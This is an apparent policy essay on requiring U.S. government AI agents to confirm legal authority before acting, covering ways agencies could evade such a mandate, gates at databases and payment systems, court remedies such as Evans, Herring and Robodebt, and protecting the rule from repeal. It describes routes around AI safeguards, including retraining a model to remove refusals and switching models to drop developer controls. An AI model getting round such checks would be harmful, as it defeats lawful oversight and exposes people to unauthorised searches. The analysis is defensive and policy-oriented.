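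New models would cause further delays. Developers release them several times a year, and test results for one may not hold for the next. If each replacement needed its own act of Congress, agencies might keep running older, less secure models. Congress could automatically allow any replacement that passed the original tests. It could also guarantee a vote on new systems within a fixed period, as it has for some trade agreements.

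The funding condition would be faster because agencies would need test results for each system rather than a new vote in Congress. Congress could apply the condition broadly and reserve individual votes for a few systems, such as one that chooses whom to investigate nationwide.

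## Government-built models, open-weight models and other ways around a mandate

A purchasing rule covers only the AI systems an agency buys. An agency can avoid it by training its own model, downloading an open-weight one, altering a model it already has, using AI inside a contractor's product, or borrowing another agency's system. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so an agency that switched to one would lose little capability. Congress could cover all five cases by applying the authorization mandate to the use of AI and by placing the external gate at the database, payment system or weapon. Agencies could still buy personal data without a warrant where the law allows it.

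### What a purchasing rule leaves out

Federal purchasing rules define acquisition as obtaining goods or services by contract with appropriated money. The White House's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applies only to AI "acquired by or on behalf of covered agencies". A model that an agency's own engineers train falls outside that wording, and a model they download for free probably does too. OMB's companion memorandum on use, M-25-21, also covers AI that agencies develop or use.

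Suppose a tax agency wants AI to choose which returns to audit. If it buys a system, M-25-21 and M-25-22 both apply, and the contract can require an authorization check. If its staff instead run an open-weight model on the agency's own servers, neither M-25-22 nor the contract terms apply. M-25-21 still applies, but it does not require the model to confirm legal authority for each audit.

| Route | What stops applying | What still binds |
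|---|---|---|
| Training a model in-house | M-25-22; vendor contract terms | M-25-21 |
| Running an open-weight model | The same, unless the agency buys hosting or support | M-25-21; the model's public licence |
| Modifying a model | Refusals the developer trained into it | M-25-21; any contract or licence limits on changes |
| Using AI inside a contractor's product | Direct terms with the model's developer; sometimes M-25-22 | The agency's contract with the contractor; M-25-21 if the AI works on the agency's behalf |
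| Borrowing a system | Terms that bind only the agency that bought it | M-25-21, for the borrower; the lender's access rules |

The Constitution and ordinary statutes apply in every row of the table. Both memoranda exempt national security systems, so only those laws and the departments' own policies govern such systems.

### Building or downloading a model

The CIO Council, a group of federal technology chiefs, reported that agencies had developed in-house about half of the AI uses in one government-wide inventory. The share that could replace a commercial language model is probably smaller, because the inventory covers every kind of AI, including narrow tools for sorting documents or predicting demand.

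When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, it considered OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok rather than a model of its own. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of putting "multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. The government would own the computers running these companies' models.

Downloading a model is much easier than training one, but an agency that used an open-weight model would give up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group,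 uses a different index and puts the average gap since January at four months.

The American figure matters more because federal policy favours American AI and security officials would probably object to a Chinese model on a classified network. Even so, Ergo matches the best closed model of early June. An agency would have little need for a newer model to link phone locations to home addresses or sort protesters by employer.

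Government interest in open models is growing. In May the Pentagon cleared eight companies to run AI on its classified networks, including Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that DW describes as making open-source AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcement gave no availability dates for the models, so it is better evidence that the Pentagon intends to use them than that it already does.

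The larger obstacle may be the software around the model. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

Contractors are starting to sell agencies the tools to run open-weight models. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June Palantir introduced a product that lets agencies deploy and control Nvidia's open models. When an agency buys such a product, the contract could require it to include a gate that checks legal authority before the AI acts. An agency with enough skilled engineers could run the models without buying the product, and so avoid that contract requirement.

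### Changing what a model refuses

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less. If a mandate relied on trained refusal, someone could remove that behaviour after the model passed the required test. The law should therefore treat a modified model as a new system and require another test, as the Pentagon's weapons directive does after a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms.

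An agency without the weights can ask the developer to make the change. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining, through a lawsuit, a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

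Such a term does not distinguish a model that wrongly refuses to plan a supply route from one that correctly refuses to search without a warrant. A better contract would limit refusals of lawful requests and separately require the model to refuse when a listed authorization is missing.

Custom work of this kind is a normal part of military AI deals. Contract files in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) show that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes, under terms that have each company and the Pentagon share information with each other.

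### AI inside a contractor's product

The Maven Smart System, which US forces use to choose targets, contains language models from several companies. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Claude reached classified networks through Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (Fortune, 2026).

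In March, Stanley said it would take more than a month to start moving off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September, Michael was telling reporters that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Once Maven stopped using Claude, it lost any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. A gate built into Palantir's platform could have stayed in place, so a mandate should bind the product the agency uses as well as the model inside it.

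M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, meaning at its own option and not because the contract requires it. If an agency hired a firm to investigate benefit fraud and the firm chose to use an AI agent, the memo's purchasing rules might never apply to that AI. Vought only tells agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose such use. The Fourth Amendment can still apply to the firm's searches, because courts can treat a private company that searches at the government's request as the government's agent.

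The memorandum also excludes AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The exclusion applies only if the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes besides AI. The Department of the Interior (2026) repeats this exclusion in its own policy. The exclusion made sense when embedded AI suggested spellings, but an office program might now include an agent that can search every mailbox in a department.

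Agencies sometimes get AI they did not seek. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) distinguishes contracts that agencies awarded to get AI from cases in which vendors introduced it. A vendor could add an AI feature in a software update long after the purchasing review.

### Borrowing another agency's system

The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) already gives regional commands access to language models through a workspace run by the Army. If the Army's contract required an authorization check, the check would also apply to commands using that workspace. But if the Army handed over a copy of a model to run elsewhere, the copy might not include the check.

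M-25-21 makes copying more likely because it requires agencies to share custom code, models and model weights across the government, with exceptions such as classified information and contract restrictions. An agency that shares a model for protected work could also have to share the gate and its test results.

Neither memorandum covers government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, including those engaged in national defence research, because the definition of an agency leaves them out. These laboratories do sophisticated AI work. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) reports that OpenAI built tools for national laboratories working on nuclear weapons safety. If a laboratory built a model for the tax agency, M-25-21 would cover the tax agency's use of the model but not the laboratory's own use.

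A foreign government could also run a search and pass on the results. Executive Order 12333 forbids US intelligence agencies to ask others to do what it prohibits the agencies from doing, but a president can amend the order. American courts generally apply the Fourth Amendment to a foreign search only if US officials took a substantial part in it. A mandate could require agencies to get the same authorization to request a search from a partner as to run it themselves, much as San Francisco's ordinance covers results that the city's police obtain from outside agencies. The mandate would still not cover results that a partner volunteered.

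### When the law requires no authorization

Suppose the Alder County detective's AI agent has no warrant, so the phone company's gate blocks the release of a month of location history. The agent then finds a data broker selling the same month of locations, which a weather app collected. If the county's lawyers have concluded that buying data requires no warrant, the gate, working as designed, finds no legal precondition and lets the purchase go ahead. A payment gate would also approve the invoice if the county had budgeted for data services.

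Federal agencies rely on this difference between compelling data and buying it. *Carpenter* concerned an order forcing a phone company to hand over records. The Foundation for American Innovation writes that no court has decided whether agencies may buy data they would need a warrant to demand. The Supreme Court protected location data because people do not meaningfully choose to share it with their phone company, and the foundation argues that this reasoning makes the distinction hard to defend. The argument is strong for data that phones send automatically, but weaker for data from an app whose user knowingly turned on location sharing.

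AI makes the gap more serious. A purchased file covering millions of people was of limited use when an analyst had to read each record, but a model can turn it into an account of where each person sleeps, works and worships. According to Toh and Mullins, Maven already holds data from both brokers and military sensors.

An authority check will have no rule to apply to purchases of personal data unless the law changes, as it would under the two surveillance bills before Congress. Until then, a mandate could at least require the system to log each purchase and the legal opinion behind it, so that a committee or court could see how often agencies bought data they could not legally have demanded.

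### Attaching the duty to use

The simplest repair is to copy M-25-21's scope into a statute, so that the duty covers any AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, or that someone else uses on its behalf. A funding condition can do the same if it bars agencies from spending money to "develop, acquire or operate" an unchecked AI agent, which would cover the engineers' salaries and the electricity. A ban that covered only money spent to "purchase" an agent would miss an open-weight model. The condition should also apply to money from "this or any other Act", since some agencies can draw on fees or earlier appropriations.

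If Congress copies M-25-21's scope, it should not also copy its exceptions. OMB allows waivers and also exempts pilot programmes of "limited scale and duration" from the minimum practices, without setting a numerical limit on scale or duration. An agency could run an agent on real suspects for six months and call it a pilot. A statute could let pilots skip some paperwork while still requiring the authorization check.

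Using a model is also harder to detect than buying one, because a purchase leaves invoices and a vendor who knows about the deal, while a downloaded model may leave only files on an agency server. And if a duty applies to "AI", people can dispute what counts as AI, particularly when an official runs the same search with an ordinary database script.

### Putting the gate at the resource

Those arguments would matter less if the database itself demanded the warrant. A gate there treats every request alike, whether it comes from Claude, a modified open-weight model, a script or a person. The same approach could work for money and weapons:

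| Where the gate sits | What it demands | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records database | A warrant that covers the number and dates | A copy made earlier, or data from a broker |
| Treasury payment system | An appropriation available for the purpose | An unlawful contract signed before payment, or a refusal to spend |
| Weapon | A commander's signed approval of the target type, area and time | A weapon built without the gate, or false information about the target |

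The Treasury is the easiest place to install a gate that checks legal authority, because it already handles most federal payments. Databases are more scattered, and each would need its own gate. Weapons would be hardest, since military units could assemble cheap drones from commercial parts and open-weight software, and people outside the unit might not know that the gate was missing.

The 2024 ban on FBI searches of the Section 702 database made purely for criminal investigations had little practical effect, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Most searches can plausibly serve an intelligence purpose as well, and those don't need a judge's approval. A check that only requires officials to state a purpose would achieve little, because they can usually give an acceptable one. Congress would do better to require a document that someone outside the agency has to issue.

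Some harmful work, such as using public posts to pick political opponents for investigation, would not trigger a check of legal authority until investigators had enough evidence for a genuine warrant.

### Registering every system

With a register, auditors would know which systems exist and where to look for missing gates. Civilian agencies already publish a yearly inventory of AI uses. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the 2025 edition listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total, and 1,818 of them were in operation or being piloted. Brookings, a think tank, counted 170 Justice Department entries that support law enforcement, or 54% of the department's list.

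The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI without telling Congress or the public how it used the tools. Secrecy can also hide breaches of the president's orders. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency was still using one of Anthropic's models after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products. A classified register open to the intelligence and defence committees would let Congress notice such cases without making them public.

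GAO also found incomplete entries in agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, and an official who wanted to hide a system would not list it. Entries can also go out of date when a contractor replaces a model. Each entry should therefore identify the model, its version and any modifications, and the agency should update the entry before a change takes effect.

Congress could make registration largely self-enforcing by linking the register to the gates. A database would then refuse to release protected records to any system without a current entry, even one with a valid warrant. Officials would need an emergency route for a system that someone had forgotten to register. The rule would still not stop an unregistered model from working on records that the agency had copied to its own server before the gate existed.

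## Legal remedies when government AI acts without authority

When an AI agent acts without legal authority, a court may be able to stop it, undo what it did, exclude the results from evidence, compensate the people harmed or punish the officials responsible. American law provides for all of these remedies, but secrecy makes them hard to use against surveillance, and people rarely win damages from federal officers. The Supreme Court has also let prosecutors use evidence that police found by relying on out-of-date warrant databases, so evidence obtained after an AI check relied on bad data may still be admitted. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, and many are still waiting for full compensation seven years after the scheme ended.

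| Aim | Main US legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the act | Injunction | The target must find out in time, and the order may protect only the people who sued |
| Undo it | Administrative Procedure Act | The agency must have made a final decision that a court can cancel |
| Exclude its results | Exclusionary rule | Helps only people facing prosecution, and rarely covers careless errors |
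| Compensate | Section 1983 for state and local officials; mainly the Federal Tort Claims Act for federal ones | Immunity |
| Punish | Criminal civil rights law; workplace discipline | Proof of intent, and prosecutors who work for the government |

### Orders that stop or undo an act

Suppose a federal AI agent is searching the email accounts of everyone who attended a protest, without warrants. An attendee who found out could ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that such an order can generally be no broader than needed to give complete relief to the people who sued. If twenty attendees sued and won, the agency could exclude their accounts and keep searching everyone else's. The plaintiffs could argue that only a broader order would protect them, because other attendees' accounts also contain their messages.

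*CASA* did not rule out class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the Trump administration has consistently exaggerated the ruling's reach. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 nationwide injunctions against the administration before the decision and 16 since. Of the earlier 34, 14 were still in force a year after the decision. One of those 14 restricts access to the Treasury's payment systems.

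The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside unlawful agency action. Courts have generally understood this as cancelling the action for everyone, according to Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA*, though the Supreme Court has left the question open. A judge could cancel an AI agent's refusal of a benefit this way. A single database search probably isn't a final decision that a court could set aside, and a court can't reverse the fact that an agency has read someone's mailbox.

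### Arrests on cancelled warrants

In January 1991 a Phoenix police officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The patrol car's computer showed a warrant for his arrest, so the officer arrested him and found marijuana in his car. A judge had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but apparently no court clerk had told the sheriff's office, which maintained the computer record. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that prosecutors could use the marijuana as evidence. The majority reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that excluding it here would not make court clerks more careful because clerks have no stake in convictions.

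The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to police errors in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to collect something from his impounded truck, and asked a clerk to look for warrants. Coffee County had none, but neighbouring Dale County's database listed one. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, the Dale County clerk looked for the paper warrant to fax over and discovered that a court had recalled it five months earlier.

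The justices allowed the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts should exclude evidence for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent police conduct, and sometimes for "recurring or systemic negligence", but not for an isolated mistake. He added that exclusion would be justified if police had been reckless in maintaining a warrant system or had knowingly made false entries.

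Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that the sheriff's database had no electronic link to the court clerk's records, which were in the basement of the same building. Nobody routinely checked the database for accuracy. She argued that the threat of having evidence excluded would push the department to fix these problems. Her argument applies especially well to software, because an agency can repair a faulty data feed more reliably than it can train officers never to make a mistake.

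### If an AI check reads bad data

In both cases the court knew the warrant was no longer valid, but the police database still listed it as active. An external gate that queried the court's registry directly, like the one in the Alder County example, would have blocked both arrests, while a gate that relied on the police database would have allowed them.

A mandate could make some unlawful searches easier to defend. If the court's own registry still listed a cancelled warrant, prosecutors would cite *Evans* and present the gate's approval as proof that the police had reasonably relied on the registry. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in her *Evans* concurrence that police cannot reasonably rely on a system that has "no mechanism to ensure its accuracy over time" and routinely causes false arrests.

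Good logs would help defendants prove that a system had crossed that limit. In *Evans*, the evidence on error rates came from a court clerk, who estimated that such mistakes happened once every three or four years but then testified that her office had searched its files and found three more. A log that also recorded later corrections would let courts count these errors instead of relying on estimates.

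Courts would still have to decide how to interpret the error count, because even a low error rate produces many errors at high volume. If the errors all came from the same software fault and the agency knew about it, a court should treat them as systemic.

Neither case covers an AI model that misreads an accurate warrant, for example by taking August's records under a warrant for September. A judge would probably ask whether a reasonable officer would have trusted the model, so its earlier test results would be important. Congress could settle the question by writing an exclusion rule into the mandate. In *Giordano*, the wiretap case, the statute required the court to exclude the evidence, and the defendants did not have to show that police had been reckless.

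### Damages and immunity

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity protects an official unless the law was already clearly established, which usually means a court had decided a very similar case. Few such cases involve AI. A city has no qualified immunity, but it is liable only for harm caused by its own policy or custom. Knowingly buying an AI agent that skips warrant checks might count as a policy.

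No equivalent statute covers federal officers. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal agents who had searched his home without a warrant, but it has since almost closed this route. NAAG's *Supreme Court Report Egbert v. Boule* describes a 2022 case in which a man alleged that a border agent threw him to the ground, then reported him to the tax authorities in retaliation for complaining. The Court refused to allow the claims. Under its test, judges must reject a *Bivens* claim in a new setting if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create a remedy. A search by an AI agent would almost certainly count as a new setting.

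The Supreme Court may eliminate even this narrow claim. In November 2026 a nurse at a federal jail in Honolulu asked it to overrule *Bivens*, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Weighs Ending Decades-Old Bivens Doctrine*.

The best alternative to suing federal officers personally is usually the Federal Tort Claims Act, according to experts interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* (2026). The Act lets people sue the United States for wrongs by its employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so a claimant would have to blame a person, such as the engineer who connected the agent to a database without a check on its legal authority. The government is also immune from claims over employees' policy choices, and could argue that deploying the agent was one. A rule requiring such checks would weaken that defence, because employees have no discretion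 to ignore a specific legal duty.

Illinois and New York have recently passed laws that let people sue federal agents for violating their constitutional rights, according to Bolts' *This Maine Lawsuit is Testing the Boundaries of Suing Federal Immigration Agents*. Stark writes in *State Created Damages Remedies Against Federal Officials* (2026) that older laws in California, Maine, Massachusetts and New Jersey also appear to allow such claims. The Justice Department has sued to block the Illinois law, citing the supremacy of federal law and the federal government's immunity from state regulation (Chicago Bar Association, 2026).

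A Maine case is testing these routes. *ICE Wrongfully Arrested Him* (Thompson, 2026) describes a Colombian engineer who had a work visa and identification that proved his legal status. According to his lawsuit, immigration agents smashed his car window, arrested him and drove him to another state. They released him that evening, after realizing they had no reason to hold him.

### Prosecution and discipline

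Federal law makes it a crime for an official to willfully deprive someone of a constitutional right. Thompson notes that officers are rarely charged with crimes for abusing civilians. The executive branch decides whether to bring federal charges, and the president can pardon anyone convicted. State prosecutors can charge federal officers too, but those officers are immune if federal law authorized what they did and they reasonably thought it necessary. *Trump v. United States* gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and an older ruling protects them from damages suits over such acts. Prosecutors are not known to have used the criminal penalties in spending law.

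Proving intent would be hard if an official could blame the software. A gate that checks legal authority before the AI acts would make intent easier to prove, because an official who switched the gate off just after it blocked an action could not plausibly claim ignorance.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia bases some social security benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015, a government system took people's yearly income figures from the tax office, divided them evenly into fortnightly amounts, and compared these with the earnings people had reported while on benefits. If someone appeared to have earned more than they reported and did not explain the difference, the government declared a debt.

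Suppose a student received benefits for half the year with no earnings, then worked for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 a fortnight. The tax office would record A$13,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden A$500 every fortnight while on benefits.

Victoria Legal Aid argued in court submissions that the law allowed a debt "if, and only if" the person had not been entitled to the payment. Average earnings could not show that. A simple authorization check would have stopped the scheme by blocking any debt unless the file contained evidence of earnings in each fortnight.

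Deanna Amato, a local government worker, learned of the $2,754 debt the government claimed she owed when it took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says that after she sued, officials obtained her real earnings from her former employer and bank and found that she had been overpaid by $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty it had added and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the resulting order, in which the court found "no probative material" for assuming that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

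The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more. The government collected about $751 million of this from about 381,000 people. It continued even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. Those decisions helped the people who appealed but did not make the government change the system for everyone else.

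### What the Royal Commission uncovered

In 2020 the government promised refunds, and in 2021, before much of the evidence was public, it settled a class action for a further $112 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, began work in 2022 and reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, and that a briefing to ministers in early 2015 had warned that the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

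With these documents, victims could allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. They challenged the 2021 settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million in costs. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

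Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. The court expects the last assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the Robodebt scheme began. Close relatives and partners of someone who died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result.

Punishment has been even slower. The Royal Commission recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, and in 2025 the Mansfield Courier reported that Australia's anti-corruption commission was investigating six people.

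Robodebt's victims could find out that something was wrong because they received letters or lost money. They also had a class action and an independent inquiry. People whose data an AI agent has secretly searched may have no such warning, class action or inquiry.

### Who could sue, and how they would know

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they feared that the government was collecting their messages. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they could not show that surveillance of them was "certainly impending". The government had told the court that it would notify defendants if it used evidence from this surveillance against them, but it later emerged that prosecutors had not been doing so.

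People who know they were surveilled may still be unable to get a remedy in court. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men sued over an informant whom the FBI had sent into California mosques. The Supreme Court held that FISA's procedure for judges to examine secret surveillance evidence in private does not displace the state secrets privilege, so the government can still ask a court to dismiss such a case to protect secret information.

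Congress can create a right to sue but cannot remove the need for a real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages over the false flags. A person might therefore have no case over a false entry that no AI agent ever used, while someone whose messages an agent had read would have a much stronger claim.

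A mandate should require agencies to tell people when an AI agent has searched their data without authority. The Wiretap Act already requires notice to the target within 90 days after a tap ends or a judge rejects an emergency application, unless a judge allows a delay. A gate's log could automatically identify most of the people affected. Where notice would expose a continuing investigation, a court could appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue on their behalf.

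### New remedies

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should create a damages claim for rights violations by federal AI. Congress could model the claim on an existing law that lets people sue the United States for at least $10,000 over certain willful surveillance violations. It could drop the willfulness requirement, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove what an official or a machine intended. At $10,000 each, the roughly 100 improper FBI searches implied by the 2025 figures would cost $1 million, and the 45,000 implied by the 2021 volume would cost $450 million. The cost would therefore rise as agencies automated more searches. But a central government fund normally pays such judgments, so for the agency to bear the cost, Congress would have to make it repay the fund from its own budget.

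Suing the vendor is less promising. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor is generally not liable for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail, if the contractor followed it and warned of known dangers. So if an agency ordered a system without a gate, the company that built it could avoid liability. Broad liability would also be unfair to a developer that, like Anthropic, cannot see how the government uses its model. Congress could make vendors liable for what they control, such as a gate that doesn't work as promised. If a vendor lied about the gate to get paid, a whistleblower could already sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

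Congress could also invalidate any act taken without a recorded check. This would work well for debts, penalties and benefit refusals, because a court can reverse them, and it would spare victims from proving fault. It would do little for someone whose messages an agency had already read. A crude version could hurt the public. If the checking system failed for a day, thousands of correct benefit payments might become void, and the government could demand the money back.

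The rule should therefore protect only the person the act harms, and the act should stand if the agency proves that it had legal authority at the time. That would reverse the burden of proof under Robodebt, where people had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing.

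## Protecting a mandate from repeal and neglect

Congress can repeal an authorization mandate by an ordinary vote, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A constitutional amendment, a default ban or a clause that later laws must expressly override would make repeal slower or more visible, but none is secure. Neglect is probably the greater danger. A president can leave a law on the books while emptying the board that oversees it, narrowing its terms or declining to enforce it, and the Trump administration did all three to various laws in 2025 and 2026.

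### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

Suppose Congress required the FBI's AI agents to confirm a warrant before each search, and added that only a two-thirds vote of both chambers could repeal the requirement. A later Congress could almost certainly still repeal it by a simple majority. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that, for general legislation, it "can never be controverted" that a legislature can repeal any act an earlier one had the power to pass.

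*Fletcher* also set a limit on repeal. Georgia's legislature had sold a huge area of land after its members took bribes, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Marshall held that the state could not take the land back from innocent later buyers. This limit protects property that people acquired under the old law, so it would do little to protect an authorization check from repeal, because the check governs future acts.

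The rule is much older than the United States. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, cites the English jurist William Blackstone, who quoted Cicero's remark that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal. American courts have applied it to small matters. In 1879 the Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" in the town of Canfield.

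In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that the rule against entrenchment has no good justification and that legislatures should be free to bind their successors. Their answer to Cicero's puzzle is to write the two-thirds requirement so that it covers itself as well as the rest of the law, which prevents a simple majority from repealing the requirement first and then the law. Entrenchment would let a government make promises that lenders and allies could believe, and let legislators commit to a decision they expect to be tempted to reverse. Posner and Vermeule also call sunsets the "mirror image" of entrenchment, because a sunset also controls a later legislature, and they point out that nobody thinks sunsets are unconstitutional.

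The comparison with sunsets is incomplete because a later majority can pass an expired law again by an ordinary vote but cannot repeal an entrenched one that way. In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) add that entrenchment would let Congress in effect amend the Constitution by majority vote. They think entrenchment is generally desirable only if a law must pass by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. A mandate that passed the Senate with 51 votes but needed 67 to repeal would not meet that condition. The Supreme Court has kept the traditional rule against entrenchment, and Posner and Vermeule themselves take no position on whether judges should enforce an entrenched law against a later legislature.

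Senate procedure gives statutes some practical protection from repeal, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Executive memoranda lack this protection, and the White House budget office replaced its 2024 AI rules after about a year without asking Congress.

Contract terms are also easy to remove if the vendor agrees, and a vendor that wants more government business has a strong incentive to let the agency delete an authorization check. A vendor that objects may receive damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks.

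### Constitutional amendments and higher law

In November 2020, Michigan voters amended their state constitution to require a warrant for access to a person's electronic data or communications. According to GameTimePA's *2020 Michigan Proposal 2* (2020), 88.7% voted yes. A later legislature cannot repeal the requirement on its own, because voters would have to approve the change.

The amendment may have changed police work very little. *Ballot Proposal 20-2* (Jackson, Baker and Siracuse, 2020), an analysis for the state senate, projected negligible costs because police generally obtained warrants already. Some critics called the measure redundant. The amendment requires a warrant under the same conditions as a house search, for which courts recognize exceptions such as consent and exigent circumstances. *Scope of Search Warrant*, a Michigan Courts guide for judges, quotes a ruling that the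 state's search clause is "substantively similar" to the Fourth Amendment.

Montana's similar amendment leaves a larger gap. About 82% of voters approved it in 2022, and according to KTVH's *Montana passes electronic data privacy ballot measure*, it changed just 11 words of the state constitution. The new words protect electronic data from unreasonable searches but do not mention buying it. The legislature addressed purchases separately in 2025, in what EFF, a digital rights group, describes as the first state law to close the data broker loophole. The Montana Code Annotated's *Governmental entities may not purchase data* (2025) bars state and local bodies from buying listed kinds of data without a warrant or a court-issued subpoena. A later legislature could repeal that statute without changing the amendment.

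Neither amendment binds federal agents or requires software to check for a warrant. A federal amendment would need the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is implausible for a rule about software. State amendments are more realistic and are best suited to protecting the legal precondition, such as the need for a warrant. A statute can then require AI to check that the precondition has been met.

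A higher layer of law can protect a rule in a similar way. Hungary's parliament could not repeal the EU's limits on live face recognition, though it passed a law that arguably broke them. EU lawmakers can still weaken their own rules, as when they postponed the authorization duty for recorded footage. In the United States, Congress could bind state police this way, but only the Constitution could bind Congress.

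### Statutes that resist later statutes

The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 limits when government may burden religious practice. The U.S. Code (1994) applies it to every later federal statute "unless such law explicitly excludes such application by reference to this chapter". In 2014 the Supreme Court used the act to exempt some companies from a rule on insurance coverage for contraception that regulators issued under a 2010 statute. Lewiston argues in *RFRA as Legislative Entrenchment* that letting the act override later federal statutes is unconstitutional.

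A mandate could copy this clause by stating that no later law lets a government AI agent skip an authorization check unless that law refers to the mandate. But the U.S. Supreme Court has made clear that such clauses are weak. *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) concerned an 1871 statute under which a new law reduces penalties for past crimes only if it does so "expressly". In 2010 Congress shortened sentences for crack cocaine offences without saying whether the change covered earlier crimes. The court applied the shorter sentences to people who committed their crimes before the change but were sentenced after it. It reasoned that Congress can override an earlier statute by clear implication, without "magical passwords". Four justices dissented from the result, but Justice Antonin Scalia agreed in his dissent that such requirements are ineffective.

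The clause would still help against vague laws. If a later act told the FBI to "use AI to speed up investigations", a court could read it together with the mandate and conclude that the check still applied. But if the act plainly allowed AI to run searches without checking for warrants, it would override the mandate.

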